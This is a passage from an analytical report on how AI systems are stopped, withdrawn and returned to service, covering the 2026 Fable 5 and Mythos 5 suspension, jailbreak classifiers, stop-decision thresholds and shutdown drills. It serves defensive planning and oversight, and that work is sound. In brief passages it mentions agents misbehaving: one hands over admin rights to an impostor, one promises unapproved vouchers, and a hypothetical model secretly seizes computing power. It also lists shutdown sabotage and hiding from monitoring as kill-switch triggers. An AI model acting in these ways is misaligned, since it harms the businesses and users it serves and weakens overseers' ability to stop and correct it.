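Perez's forty instruments include national and state laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. The California act, a marginal case, requires a provider to cancel a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content.

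Perez's count of seven out of forty would be higher if he had included laws that don't deal specifically with AI. He left out rules for particular activities, such as driving, and his forty don't include general privacy or export law. Italy used data protection law to ban ChatGPT, and the United States apparently used export law against Fable 5. Governments can therefore stop AI systems in more cases than his count covers, but they may have to use laws written for other purposes.

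Perez also claims that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. These frameworks are the companies' published policies for handling the most serious risks of their models. He compares four documents. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment in certain circumstances. OpenAI promises to halt further development if a model reaches a critical danger level without adequate safeguards, and Google DeepMind would withhold a model from release. Microsoft's general Responsible AI Standard goes a little further. If evidence shows that a system isn't fit for one of its intended uses, the developer must stop promoting that use, fix the problem "or discontinue the system".

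Four documents are too few to show that no company's framework provides for taking a released model off the market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, and a single one with such a provision would disprove the claim. Perez's own survey also contains a partial exception. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its risks are unacceptable. Each company decides for itself what is unacceptable, but the commitment is in writing and covers models already in use.

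His broader complaint has better support. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. These scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do. OpenAI has paused its own models several times, and a company could ignore a strict policy.

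Vague wording also protects companies legally. Under California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a statement such as "we may consider withdrawing the model" is hard to violate. A useful commitment would name the person who decides, the evidence that requires a withdrawal, and the number of hours the company has to carry it out.

### Should governments have a power to stop AI systems?

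The best argument for letting the government order a withdrawal is that the company running a dangerous model also earns money from it and usually knows the most about it. A provider that withdraws its best model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and it doesn't bear all of the harm if the model helps someone attack a hospital. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted this argument two days before the June directive. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for government power to block models judged unacceptably risky on the basis of those tests.

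A public authority may also be the only body that can make several companies act together. When each company controls only part of what an agent does, a legal order could require them all to act in the same hour.

Opponents point to how the government used its power in June. CEPA notes that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the U.S. government then had it disabled within 24 hours of a company's complaint. The same administration was already in court with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may have had good security reasons, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the order came from those reasons or from a political grudge.

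A mistaken stop can also do serious harm, for example to a hospital that depends on the model. Officials may know less than the provider about which customers it would hurt. Other countries will hesitate to build on American models if the US government can switch them off without giving reasons.

Several critics of the June order wanted to improve the power to order withdrawals rather than abolish it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author had supported every serious attempt to make AI oversight reviewable, objected that the administration had picked "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process, and Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also wants Congress to settle the question.

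A narrow power written into law seems better than none, because the government has already acted without one. But a new law would help only if it also limited the government's existing powers. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act and left export law unchanged, Commerce could still send another private letter and avoid the Act's conditions and deadlines.

A good law would require evidence of serious and imminent harm, and a written order that names the models, accounts or functions to stop. The order should expire after a short period unless officials renew it with new evidence. In June, such an order might have first targeted the jailbreak and the hacking functions, and left Fable 5 available for other uses, such as translation.

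The company also has to verify that an order is genuine. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An employee could make a similar mistake on receiving an urgent email on a Friday evening that appears to come from the Department of Homeland Security. Providers should agree on a phone number and a verification procedure with the relevant agency in advance, and occasionally test them with a false order.

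## When can a withdrawn system be put back into service?

Putting a system back into service is a separate decision from stopping it and needs stronger evidence. People can reasonably stop a system on a suspicion, because a mistaken stop often means losing only a few days of service. A week without incidents after the stop is no reason to restart the system, because it couldn't have caused any while it was off.

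Suppose the online shop finds out why its refund agent was acting oddly. Some customers had asked for a voucher in their replies, and the agent had begun promising vouchers that nobody had approved. The shop rewrites the agent's instructions, then gives the same replies to the old and new versions on a test copy. The old version has to fail this test, because otherwise the staff haven't reproduced the fault and the new version's success means little. Before the restart, the shop also has to settle the 12 unfinished refunds and decide whether to honour the vouchers.

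A stopped system can also start again without anyone deciding to restart it. Perez describes a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, which its engineer parked on a slope in Quebec in July 2013. He hadn't applied enough hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on its air brakes. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters switched it off, as railway instructions directed, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Similarly, if an agent's pause is only a setting on one server, an engineer who restarts that server for maintenance may restart the agent too. The shop should therefore leave the agent's keys cancelled until it has decided to bring the agent back.

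### What changes before a return

A withdrawn system can come back after any of four changes, alone or together.

| What changes | Effect | What stays the same | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, through more training or a rollback | The model behaves differently | Any fault in the software around it | New tests of everything important, because retraining can disturb other behaviour |
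| A safeguard around the model | The safeguard stops some requests or answers | The model's underlying ability | Attempts to get past the safeguard, and a count of the harmless requests it stops |
| Who may use the system, or for what | The fault reaches fewer people or tasks | The fault | Reliable checks on who the users are and what they do |
| The order behind the withdrawal | The provider may offer the system again | The system itself | An explanation of why the original reason no longer applies |

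Some returns need none of these, as when OpenAI briefly brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT because users wanted it. The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 involved the last three. Vercel resells access to models, and Zheng (2026) told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that Fable 5 was the same model as before the suspension and that only its safety classifiers had changed.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back

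Mythos 5 came back first, on Friday 26 June 2026, two weeks after the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 organisations, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). In a statement quoted by DW, Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

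The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said the decision was based on Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

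Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July on Anthropic's own platforms: its API, the Claude app, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Anthropic promised to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access followed soon afterwards. The wait on AWS was apparently short, since Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) is also dated 1 July.

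Access to Mythos 5 remained narrower after the licence requirement ended, and not everyone who had used the model before regained access. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other security partners, including those abroad.

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government based that decision on who would use the model. According to Semafor, officials had been concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China; they reportedly meant a South Korean telecoms company. A list of approved American organisations addresses that concern but not the jailbreak. When the list came out, Axios noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak.

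### The new classifier

Four days later, Anthropic said it had responded to the jailbreak by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers reported. In the rest, it says, Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

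The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its classifiers at the June launch to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only material in this margin, and an attacker has to get much further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's technique reached only material in the margin.

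Anthropic hasn't said how many harmless requests the new classifier blocks, but even a low rate would matter. Suppose users send a million coding requests, and 100 of them come from attackers using the reported technique. If a classifier blocks 99 of those 100 and 1% of the rest, it blocks 9,999 harmless requests, which is about 99% of everything it blocks. An agent that makes 50 harmless requests would have about a 40% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Zheng advised developers to set up a fallback model for this reason.

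*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users soon complained, with some saying that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding and refused basic biology questions. The biology refusals probably had another cause, since Anthropic built the new classifier for a hacking technique and Fable 5 had had biology filters since its launch. Anthropic said it would spend the coming weeks improving how its classifiers tell misuse from legitimate requests. Customers had to decide whether to go back. A hospital that had used Fable 5 for translation would need to rerun its 200 test notes, because the service around the model had changed even though the model was the same.

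### What the 99% figure shows

The 99% figure is Anthropic's own, and it describes one layer of defence against one technique. The company doesn't say how many attempts it made or how far it varied the wording. Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse across requests, so the true risk could be much lower.

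The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tested the safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI's review came before the department lifted the controls. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is support from outside the company, but Anthropic's announcement includes none of CAISI's results. If the old safeguards were already that strong, their strength doesn't explain what changed between 12 June and 30 June to let Fable 5 return.

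If Anthropic is right that the original finding was minor, the new classifier removed very little danger, and Fable 5 was about as safe when the government stopped it as when it came back. If officials were right that the jailbreak revealed a deeper weakness, blocking that one technique doesn't show that a related one would fail. Either way, the 99% figure is weak evidence that a dangerous model had become safe.

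It does show that Anthropic could close a reported gap within three weeks, which matters because the company expects more jailbreaks. When Fable 5 returned, the company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and that expert testers were still trying.

### How aircraft return to service

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and policies and found no rule in any of them on who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has no conditions for resuming service either. Perez recommends that every stop order include the conditions for resumption and name who may certify that the company has met them.

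Perez points out that the June case was still handled sensibly, with a validated fix and a staged return. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the lack of a set process as the main lesson.

Aviation has a process for returning a withdrawn system to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, days after the second of two crashes and before anyone had established the cause. Investigators traced the problem to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and to how it interacted with a sensor and the pilots. The certification process had also failed to prevent the problem. The aircraft's return to service therefore required new software, new pilot training, a regulatory review and a fresh certification.

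The FAA lifted its ban on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. It also issued a directive listing the corrective work that airlines had to complete on every aircraft "before further flight", so each aircraft stayed on the ground after the ban ended until its airline had done the work.

The grounding order set no date for the return. The planes could fly again once there was proof that the airlines had removed the risk, even if the accident investigation wasn't finished. The FAA took the same approach with the Boeing 787 in 2013, after two battery incidents, and let airlines fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. So the people who approve a return need to know enough about the cause to judge whether the repair removes the danger, but they may not need to know everything about it.

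An AI regulator could do as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, publishing the conditions for return and checking each installation. A provider would have to show that the new safeguard works on each cloud platform before reopening there, since a fix on one doesn't protect users of another. Approval would go out of date faster for a model than for an aircraft, because people keep looking for new ways past a classifier, and nobody attacks a repaired flight computer in the same way. A formal process can also approve an unsafe system, as the FAA's did when it certified the MAX before the crashes.

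### Returning in stages

A staged return limits the damage if the repair fails. OpenAI restored its long-running internal model this way, with limited access and a stronger monitor. The shop could do the same with the 138 refunds its agent never started:

1. The agent prepares five refunds, and a member of staff approves each one before any money moves.
2. It pays the next 30 by itself, with a spending limit of $2,400. Staff check every payment and email the same day.
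3. It pays the remaining 103, while staff check a sample.

Before restarting the agent, the shop should write down what will stop it again, such as a duplicate payment, a promised voucher or a difference between the ledger and the payment company's records, because people are inclined to explain away a small discrepancy after a morning that went well. A short trial also proves little, since 30 correct refunds are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

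A provider has to choose its first group of users according to what it wants to learn. Trusted organisations can show whether the service runs properly and whether it blocks too much or too little of their work. They aren't attacking the safeguard, so other people have to test whether it stops attackers. Anthropic invited security researchers to report new jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, and announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports day and night.

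Lutnick's condition for a new suspension is a change in circumstances, which gives customers little to plan with. Anthropic is drafting something more useful with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners: a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily people can find the technique.

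By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others because the technique was apparently simple. The draft doesn't explain how to combine the scores, so a company and a government could agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

### The rush after reopening

A system can fail again in the first hours after it returns to service. Suppose a hosted system receives 1,000 agent tasks an hour, can handle 1,200, and has been off for six hours. If customers' software saved every task, 6,000 are waiting when it reopens. New tasks keep arriving, so the system can clear only 200 old ones an hour and needs 30 hours to catch up. It can accept 20 tasks a minute, and if customers' software resubmits every rejected task each minute, the repeated requests may overload the system and bring it down again.

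The provider can prevent this by readmitting customers in groups and having their software wait a random time, which gets longer after each rejection, before trying again. A usage cap also helps. Anthropic at first let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, which limited the load whether or not that was the purpose.

A rush of requests also strains the reviewers who monitor the repaired system. If they can examine 100 flagged cases a day and the backlog produces 600 on the first day, 500 will go unexamined that day, when the reviewers know least about the new safeguard. The provider should therefore restore service only as fast as its reviewers can examine flagged cases, even if its machines could handle more traffic.

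Saved tasks may also be out of date. If the shop's staff paid 40 of the 138 customers by bank transfer while the agent was off, and nobody updated its list, the agent would pay those 40 again and cost the shop $3,200. The payment company's duplicate check doesn't cover bank transfers. Every saved task should have an expiry time, and the agent should check the current records before acting on one. Staff can approve or delete expired tasks before they give the agent new keys.

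## How should design for shutdown differ between the four kinds of deployment?

A company's priorities in preparing for a shutdown should depend on the kind of deployment. An insurer with an internal assistant should focus mostly on keeping its staff in practice at working without it, while a shop with a refund agent should focus mostly on looking after its records and keys.

| | Internal assistant | Agent in a production system | Access by organisation | Shared hosted model |
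|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the switch | The organisation that offers it | The deployer, with help from the owners of connected systems | The provider | The provider or cloud company |
| Smallest unit that can be stopped | One user or one feature | One task or one key | One key or account | One function, or one customer |
| Safe state | Nobody can use it, and staff know which drafts are unchecked | No half-done tasks, working keys or waiting jobs | The blocked organisation's requests fail and everyone else's succeed | The model is off, and customers' important work continues without it |
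| Speed needed | An hour is usually enough | Seconds during an attack, minutes otherwise | Minutes for an attack, weeks for a contract dispute | Minutes for one dangerous function; advance warning for the whole model if possible |
| Fallback | An older model, or staff working unaided | Simple software, or people | Another provider, which the customer has to arrange | A tested model from another provider |
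| Test that proves it works | Staff do a normal day's work without it | Staff cut it off at random moments, and the totals still match | The provider blocks one invented client without affecting its neighbour | Customers lose the model for an hour and keep their important work going |

### Why the needs differ

A person reads an internal assistant's output before acting on it, so stopping the assistant leaves little to clean up. An agent makes payments that nobody checks first, so stopping it slowly costs money and stopping it abruptly leaves work half done.

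*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) turns this difference into a requirement that designers can check. It applies hazard analysis methods from industries such as aviation to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI laboratory, with controls pieced together from public documents. One of its constraints is that overseers must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the system can carry it out. If they can't, the laboratory has to slow the system down or hold back its output until they catch up.

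An internal assistant usually meets this constraint without special engineering, because a person has to send each letter it writes. An agent that makes a payment every ten seconds needs more design work. In the public documents, a person reviews a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends, and in 30 minutes this agent makes 180 payments. A shop that wants no more than ten unreviewed payments could slow the agent to one every three minutes, or let it work at full speed and hold each payment for half an hour before sending it. Holding is better for refunds, since customers will hardly notice the delay, but a stolen card needs to be frozen immediately.

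How quickly a provider should cut off a single organisation depends on the reason. Three weeks is too long to leave an attacker with access, but a customer being cut off because its owner has changed may need more time than that.

A shared model is hard to stop safely because the harm occurs where the provider can't see it. Another of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints is that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. If it does, the owner has to restore the ability to stop the system before it continues any work that matters for safety.

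Engineers inside one laboratory can look for such dependencies, but a provider can't inspect a hospital's software or count its interpreters. If the provider took the constraint literally, it would have to cut off every hospital without a fallback, causing the harm the constraint was meant to avoid. More practically, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the provider's contracts require customers to maintain fallbacks, especially in critical infrastructure. They also warn that customers may build inadequate fallbacks, so somebody needs to check that they work.

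### When to stop on uncertain evidence

The person with the switch seldom knows whether an alarm is real. Suppose investigators need *T* hours to find out. If the alarm is real and the system keeps running, it does *H* dollars of harm an hour. With *p* as the chance that the alarm is real, the expected harm of waiting is *p* × *H* × *T*. Stopping costs *C* dollars for every hour of interruption, plus a one-off cost *F* for cleaning up and restarting. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

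*p* × *H* × *T* > *C* × *T* + *F*

Dividing both sides by *H* × *T* gives the rule:

*p* > (*C* + *F*/*T*) / *H*

The table applies it to invented figures, with four hours until the facts are known.

| System | Harm per hour (*H*) | Interruption per hour (*C*) | One-off cost (*F*) | Stop if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production agent, abrupt stop | $50,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | 14% |
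| Production agent, orderly stop | $50,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 5% |
| Shared model, no fallback | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | 50% |
| Shared model, tested fallback | $1,000,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 | 14% |

If there is a 10% chance that the agent is at fault, letting it run for four hours has an expected cost of $20,000. An abrupt stop costs $28,000, so a shop that can only stop abruptly should keep the agent running while it investigates. An orderly stop costs $10,000, so a shop that has prepared for one should stop the agent. Besides limiting the damage from a stop, which is its usual justification, preparation makes it reasonable to stop earlier, on weaker evidence. The provider without a fallback has to wait until there is a one in two chance that the alarm is correct, while the provider whose customers have tested substitutes can act at about one in seven.

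The threshold for an abrupt stop also depends on how long it takes to investigate. If the shop could investigate in one hour, the threshold would rise from 14% to 44%, because stopping would incur the whole one-off cost to avoid only one hour of possible harm. If nobody could investigate for 24 hours, the threshold would fall to about 6%. A company whose experts are away at weekends should therefore stop on weaker evidence on a Saturday than on a Tuesday.

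People may also misjudge *p* by confusing it with the monitor's accuracy. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a day, one of which is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will average about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones a day, so an alarm has about an 8% chance of being real. In the table, that is high enough to justify an orderly stop but not an abrupt one.

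The rule slightly favours waiting because it leaves out a later payment. If the alarm is real, the shop will have to stop the agent anyway and pay the one-off cost then. Including that payment lowers the first threshold from 14% to about 13%, and the shared model's from 50% to about 45%. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the other figures.

### What the rule leaves out

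An hourly rate of harm works for a series of wrong refunds, but not for an attack on a power grid. Suppose a shared model might help someone cause $10 billion of damage, and stopping it for four hours costs $2 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 0.02%, but nobody responding to an alarm at night can tell a 0.02% chance from a 0.2% chance. Bad guesses about refunds also average out over many alarms, while a single bad guess about a catastrophe may be impossible to recover from.

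For such dangers, it is better to decide in advance which signs require a stop. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act does this in part. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the possible triggers include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. An official wouldn't have to estimate the harm in money before acting on any of these.

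The rule also treats an orderly stop as immediate. If the stop takes half an hour, a faulty agent does another $25,000 of harm in the meantime. An orderly stop saves $18,000 in cleanup, so it is cheaper only if the chance that the alarm is real is below 72%. Above that, the shop should cut the agent off immediately and clean up afterwards.

The rule also assumes that the stop works. Axios reported in September that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. If a stop has only a 50% chance of working, the formula doubles the threshold. That would be bad advice, because a system that resists being stopped is probably more dangerous. Operators should instead have a second method that doesn't depend on the first. Carlucci and colleagues list shutting down the underlying machines, isolating the network and revoking credentials as options when the normal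 shutdown has failed.

### Why providers may wait too long

The formula includes everyone's costs, but the company that decides whether to shut down the model bears only some of them. Suppose the provider of a shared model bears half the cost of an interruption and a tenth of the harm from a dangerous model, while customers and third parties bear the rest. Stopping for four hours would cost the provider $250,000 an hour, including its share of the one-off cost, and save it at most $100,000 an hour, so it would lose money by stopping even if it were certain that the alarm was real.

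O'Brien and colleagues expect providers to hesitate to withdraw a model, for several reasons. A withdrawal breaks customers' products and damages the provider's reputation. The provider loses income during the outage, and some customers never return. It may also face legal claims if its contracts didn't reserve the right to withdraw the model. All these harms grow as customers come to depend on the model, so withdrawal becomes harder at the same time as failures become more serious.

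A provider may hesitate to withdraw a model because it fears less cautious rivals, or because it thinks withdrawal is pointless if a published model will soon have the same abilities. Competitive pressure can also weaken testing before release, which leads to more emergencies later. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed, since some companies have delayed releases to do more testing.

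Several remedies would change the provider's calculation. Governments could make providers liable for failing to withdraw a dangerous model promptly. In the invented example, if liability raised the provider's share of the harm from a tenth to a half, its threshold would fall to 50%, the same as the threshold for everyone together. Providers could also insure each other through a version of the protection and indemnity clubs in which shipowners pool large losses, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. If a club paid 80% of the provider's costs for a justified withdrawal, the provider's threshold would again be 50%, with no change in liability.

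Using both remedies at full strength would lower the threshold to 10%, and the provider would withdraw the model too readily, harming its customers. Nobody knows the real shares precisely enough to tune the remedies like this, but insurance and liability together could clearly go too far. A club would also need rules on membership and payment, so that careful companies don't pay for careless ones.

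O'Brien and colleagues also recommend emergency exceptions in contracts that promise a minimum level of service, because a provider that owes penalties for every hour offline is under pressure to restart a dangerous model. These exceptions make sense, but they shift the losses from an outage to customers without reducing them. A hospital that accepts one should ask for a lower price or help with a fallback.

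Incentives inside the company also matter. Carlucci and colleagues describe how employees might fail to stop a system even though they know they should, because they fear the consequences for themselves, assume somebody else is responsible, or have seen so many false alarms that they ignore a real one. The researchers used language models to help generate and group these scenarios, so the list describes what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does.

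They also found that AI laboratories' public documents identify an executive-level safety team that may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but don't identify anyone with the power to pause or restrict a model. Someone inside the companies may have that power, but outsiders can't tell.

### Conflicts between design aims

A company can avoid part of the choice between a fast shutdown and an orderly one by stopping irreversible actions immediately and the others in order. The refund agent loses its power to pay in the first second, while a separate program with its own key settles the unfinished refunds. This requires a key that controls only payment. If the same key also opens the order records, the shop can't stop the agent's payments without also cutting off its access to the records.

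Companies should group agents by what they share, such as a software version, a model or a source of keys, and be able to stop each group separately, because a fault in a shared part can affect every agent that uses it. Suppose a company has 300 agents and suspects a fault in one version of their software. Stopping them one by one, at two minutes each, takes ten hours. A central switch stops them all in a minute, but if each agent's interruption costs $2,000 an hour, the total is $600,000 an hour. If only 12 agents use the faulty version, a switch for that group is just as fast and the interruption costs $24,000 an hour.

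Group switches need accurate records because, as Carlucci and colleagues warn, staff may stop the wrong copy of a system, or the right one may have moved to another machine. The company should still keep the central switch for when it doesn't know which agents are affected, and local switches in case the central one fails.

Feldgoise and colleagues explain why no single shutdown method would work in every case. If someone is misusing a commercial model, the provider might block that person's network address or restrict their access. If an agent has escaped without its deployer noticing, several companies may need to coordinate broader measures to stop it. An escaped agent justifies more disruption, but the response takes longer to organise, so the companies need each other's emergency contacts beforehand.

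Some failures happen too fast for people to respond. In 2012, a software fault cost the American trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic stops for fast failures, and human decisions where monitoring misses a problem or the case needs careful thought.

Their invented example combines the two. One night, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power, and users receive unrelated answers. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. Staff conclude that someone has hacked the service, and the team leader orders a full shutdown at about 5 am without knowing the cause or waking the executives. They find out only afterwards that the model was responsible.

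The automatic limit in this example also has a weakness. Only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who can mark them, so 30% of all answers may have to be bad before 3% are marked. The essential customers who kept access also kept getting bad answers about 15% of the time.

Automatic systems should mostly take gentle measures, because false alarms are common and gentle measures cost little. Suppose a filter on the shared model costs $20,000 an hour in blocked work, has no one-off cost and prevents 60% of the harm. It is worth turning on when the chance of a real problem is above about 3%. At a 10% chance, the provider should turn on the filter automatically and leave the full shutdown to a person, who may have better evidence an hour later.

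**Protection against misuse.** A switch that can stop everything is useful to an attacker. In the example, someone who broke into the shared model's controls could cause $2 million of losses in four hours without touching the model. Switches built into hardware raise the same concern. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a 2024 proposal for AI chips with a digital licence that a regulator might have to renew periodically. The article warns that such chips could attract hackers or let governments shut down projects they don't like.

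Safeguards against a mistaken shutdown should be proportionate to the harm it would do. One person should be able to stop an internal assistant or a single agent, because a mistaken shutdown does little harm and waiting for a second person could do more. Stopping a shared model can reasonably require two people from different teams, as long as both teams have someone on duty day and night. Either person should be able to turn on a filter alone.

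Governments could misuse a switch too. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use a legal kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. According to Anadolu Agency, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue orders but give it no direct access to companies' servers. Officials could later use audits or inspections to check that the company had obeyed. Ordering a company to shut down a model is slower than using a government-controlled switch, but someone who broke into the department's computers couldn't turn the model off directly.

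A report that California published on 16 November 2026 recommends letting the state order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, although the company could ask for a temporary injunction. These rules would limit how long a wrong order lasts, but a four-hour shutdown could end before a judge had read the company's request. The recommendations need legislation to take effect.

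### A bank, a cloud company and a model provider

One system can combine several kinds of deployment. Suppose a bank uses an agent to help customers who report stolen cards. The agent freezes the card, identifies recent fraudulent payments, refunds them and orders a new card. The bank runs the agent's software on machines rented from a cloud company and uses a provider's model through the same company. This system is an agent in a production system that depends on a shared model, and the provider can also cut off the bank while still serving other customers.

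| Where someone stops it | What ends | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The bank ends the agent's program | New decisions about cases | Refunds already sent, cards waiting at the printer, helper agents, valid keys |
| The bank cancels the refund key | New refunds | Card freezes, and messages promising customers their money |
| The provider suspends the bank's account | The agent's next decision | Scheduled tasks, valid keys, the web page that accepts new reports |
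| The cloud company removes the model from its platform | The model, for all customers there | The same model through the provider's own service, which the agent may switch to |
| The cloud company disconnects the agent's machine | The agent and its timers on that machine | Queued refunds, valid keys, any backup copy elsewhere |
| A data centre loses power | Everything in that building | The same work, if a backup system moves it to another building |

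At 2 am on a Sunday, a clerk notices that 11 refunds have gone to accounts that don't belong to the customers. A thief may have stolen a key, the bank's software may be faulty, or the model may be making a new kind of mistake. Feldgoise and colleagues advise asking where an incident comes from and how to verify that the chosen measure has worked.

The bank doesn't yet know what caused this incident, but cancelling the refund key at its payment system stops the losses under all three explanations, and the bank can do it alone. To check that the cancellation worked, the clerk tries a one-cent refund with the key. The agent can meanwhile keep freezing stolen cards. It will also keep promising refunds, so the bank should replace those messages with a standard notice.

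If the clerk then finds that the agent has been unfreezing stolen cards, the bank has to stop the whole agent. Switching everything off would be unsafe, because thieves would go on spending, so a short conventional program should take over and freeze every card that a customer reports. It will annoy some customers by freezing cards unnecessarily, but it won't leave a reported stolen card open. Staff can decide on the refunds in the morning.

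The bank's own fallback could defeat a stop. Suppose its software switches to a second provider's model whenever the first provider's model stops responding. Switching is right if the first provider has withdrawn its model from everyone. But if the provider suspended the bank's account because a hijacked agent was attacking another company, the software would continue the attack with the second model. Backup systems can cause the same problem. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that AI runs across many data centres, which have backup systems to save work during an outage.

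The fallback should therefore depend on why the model stopped. If the error is for a withdrawn model, the software can switch. If it is for an account suspended for misuse, the agent should stop and call a person. If the reason is unclear, the agent should hand over to the card-freezing program. The backup copies should check for a stop order before they start, and the bank should store that order outside the cloud company's machines.

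None of the companies can see the whole incident. The bank sees the accounts, the provider may see the prompts and answers, and the cloud company sees the machines and network traffic. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers, regulators and cloud companies write a shared playbook that sets out what information each has, what each can stop, when each must inform the others, and who decides. Large customers such as the bank should be included too, since they may be the first to notice that money is missing.

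### A drill with pass and fail measures

The bank can rehearse the emergency on a test copy with invented customers and fake money. The organiser picks a time that the team on duty doesn't know, waits until 40 cases are open, and makes the agent send one refund to the wrong account. The team has to notice the problem, stop the agent, serve new customers without it and settle the unfinished cases.

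| What the bank measures | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to decision | The person on duty decides within 15 minutes | The team waits for an executive |
| Time from decision to the last refund | Under one minute | Any refund leaves later |
| Keys | Every cancelled key is refused | One key still works |
| Unfinished cases | All 40 end with the correct amount | A customer is paid twice or not at all |
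| Leftover work | No timer, helper agent or queue acts in the next 24 hours | Anything acts without a person's approval |
| Service to customers | A customer can freeze a card within five minutes throughout | Reports wait for the agent to return |
| Unplanned restart | The agent stays off when staff restart its machine | The machine or the fallback revives it |

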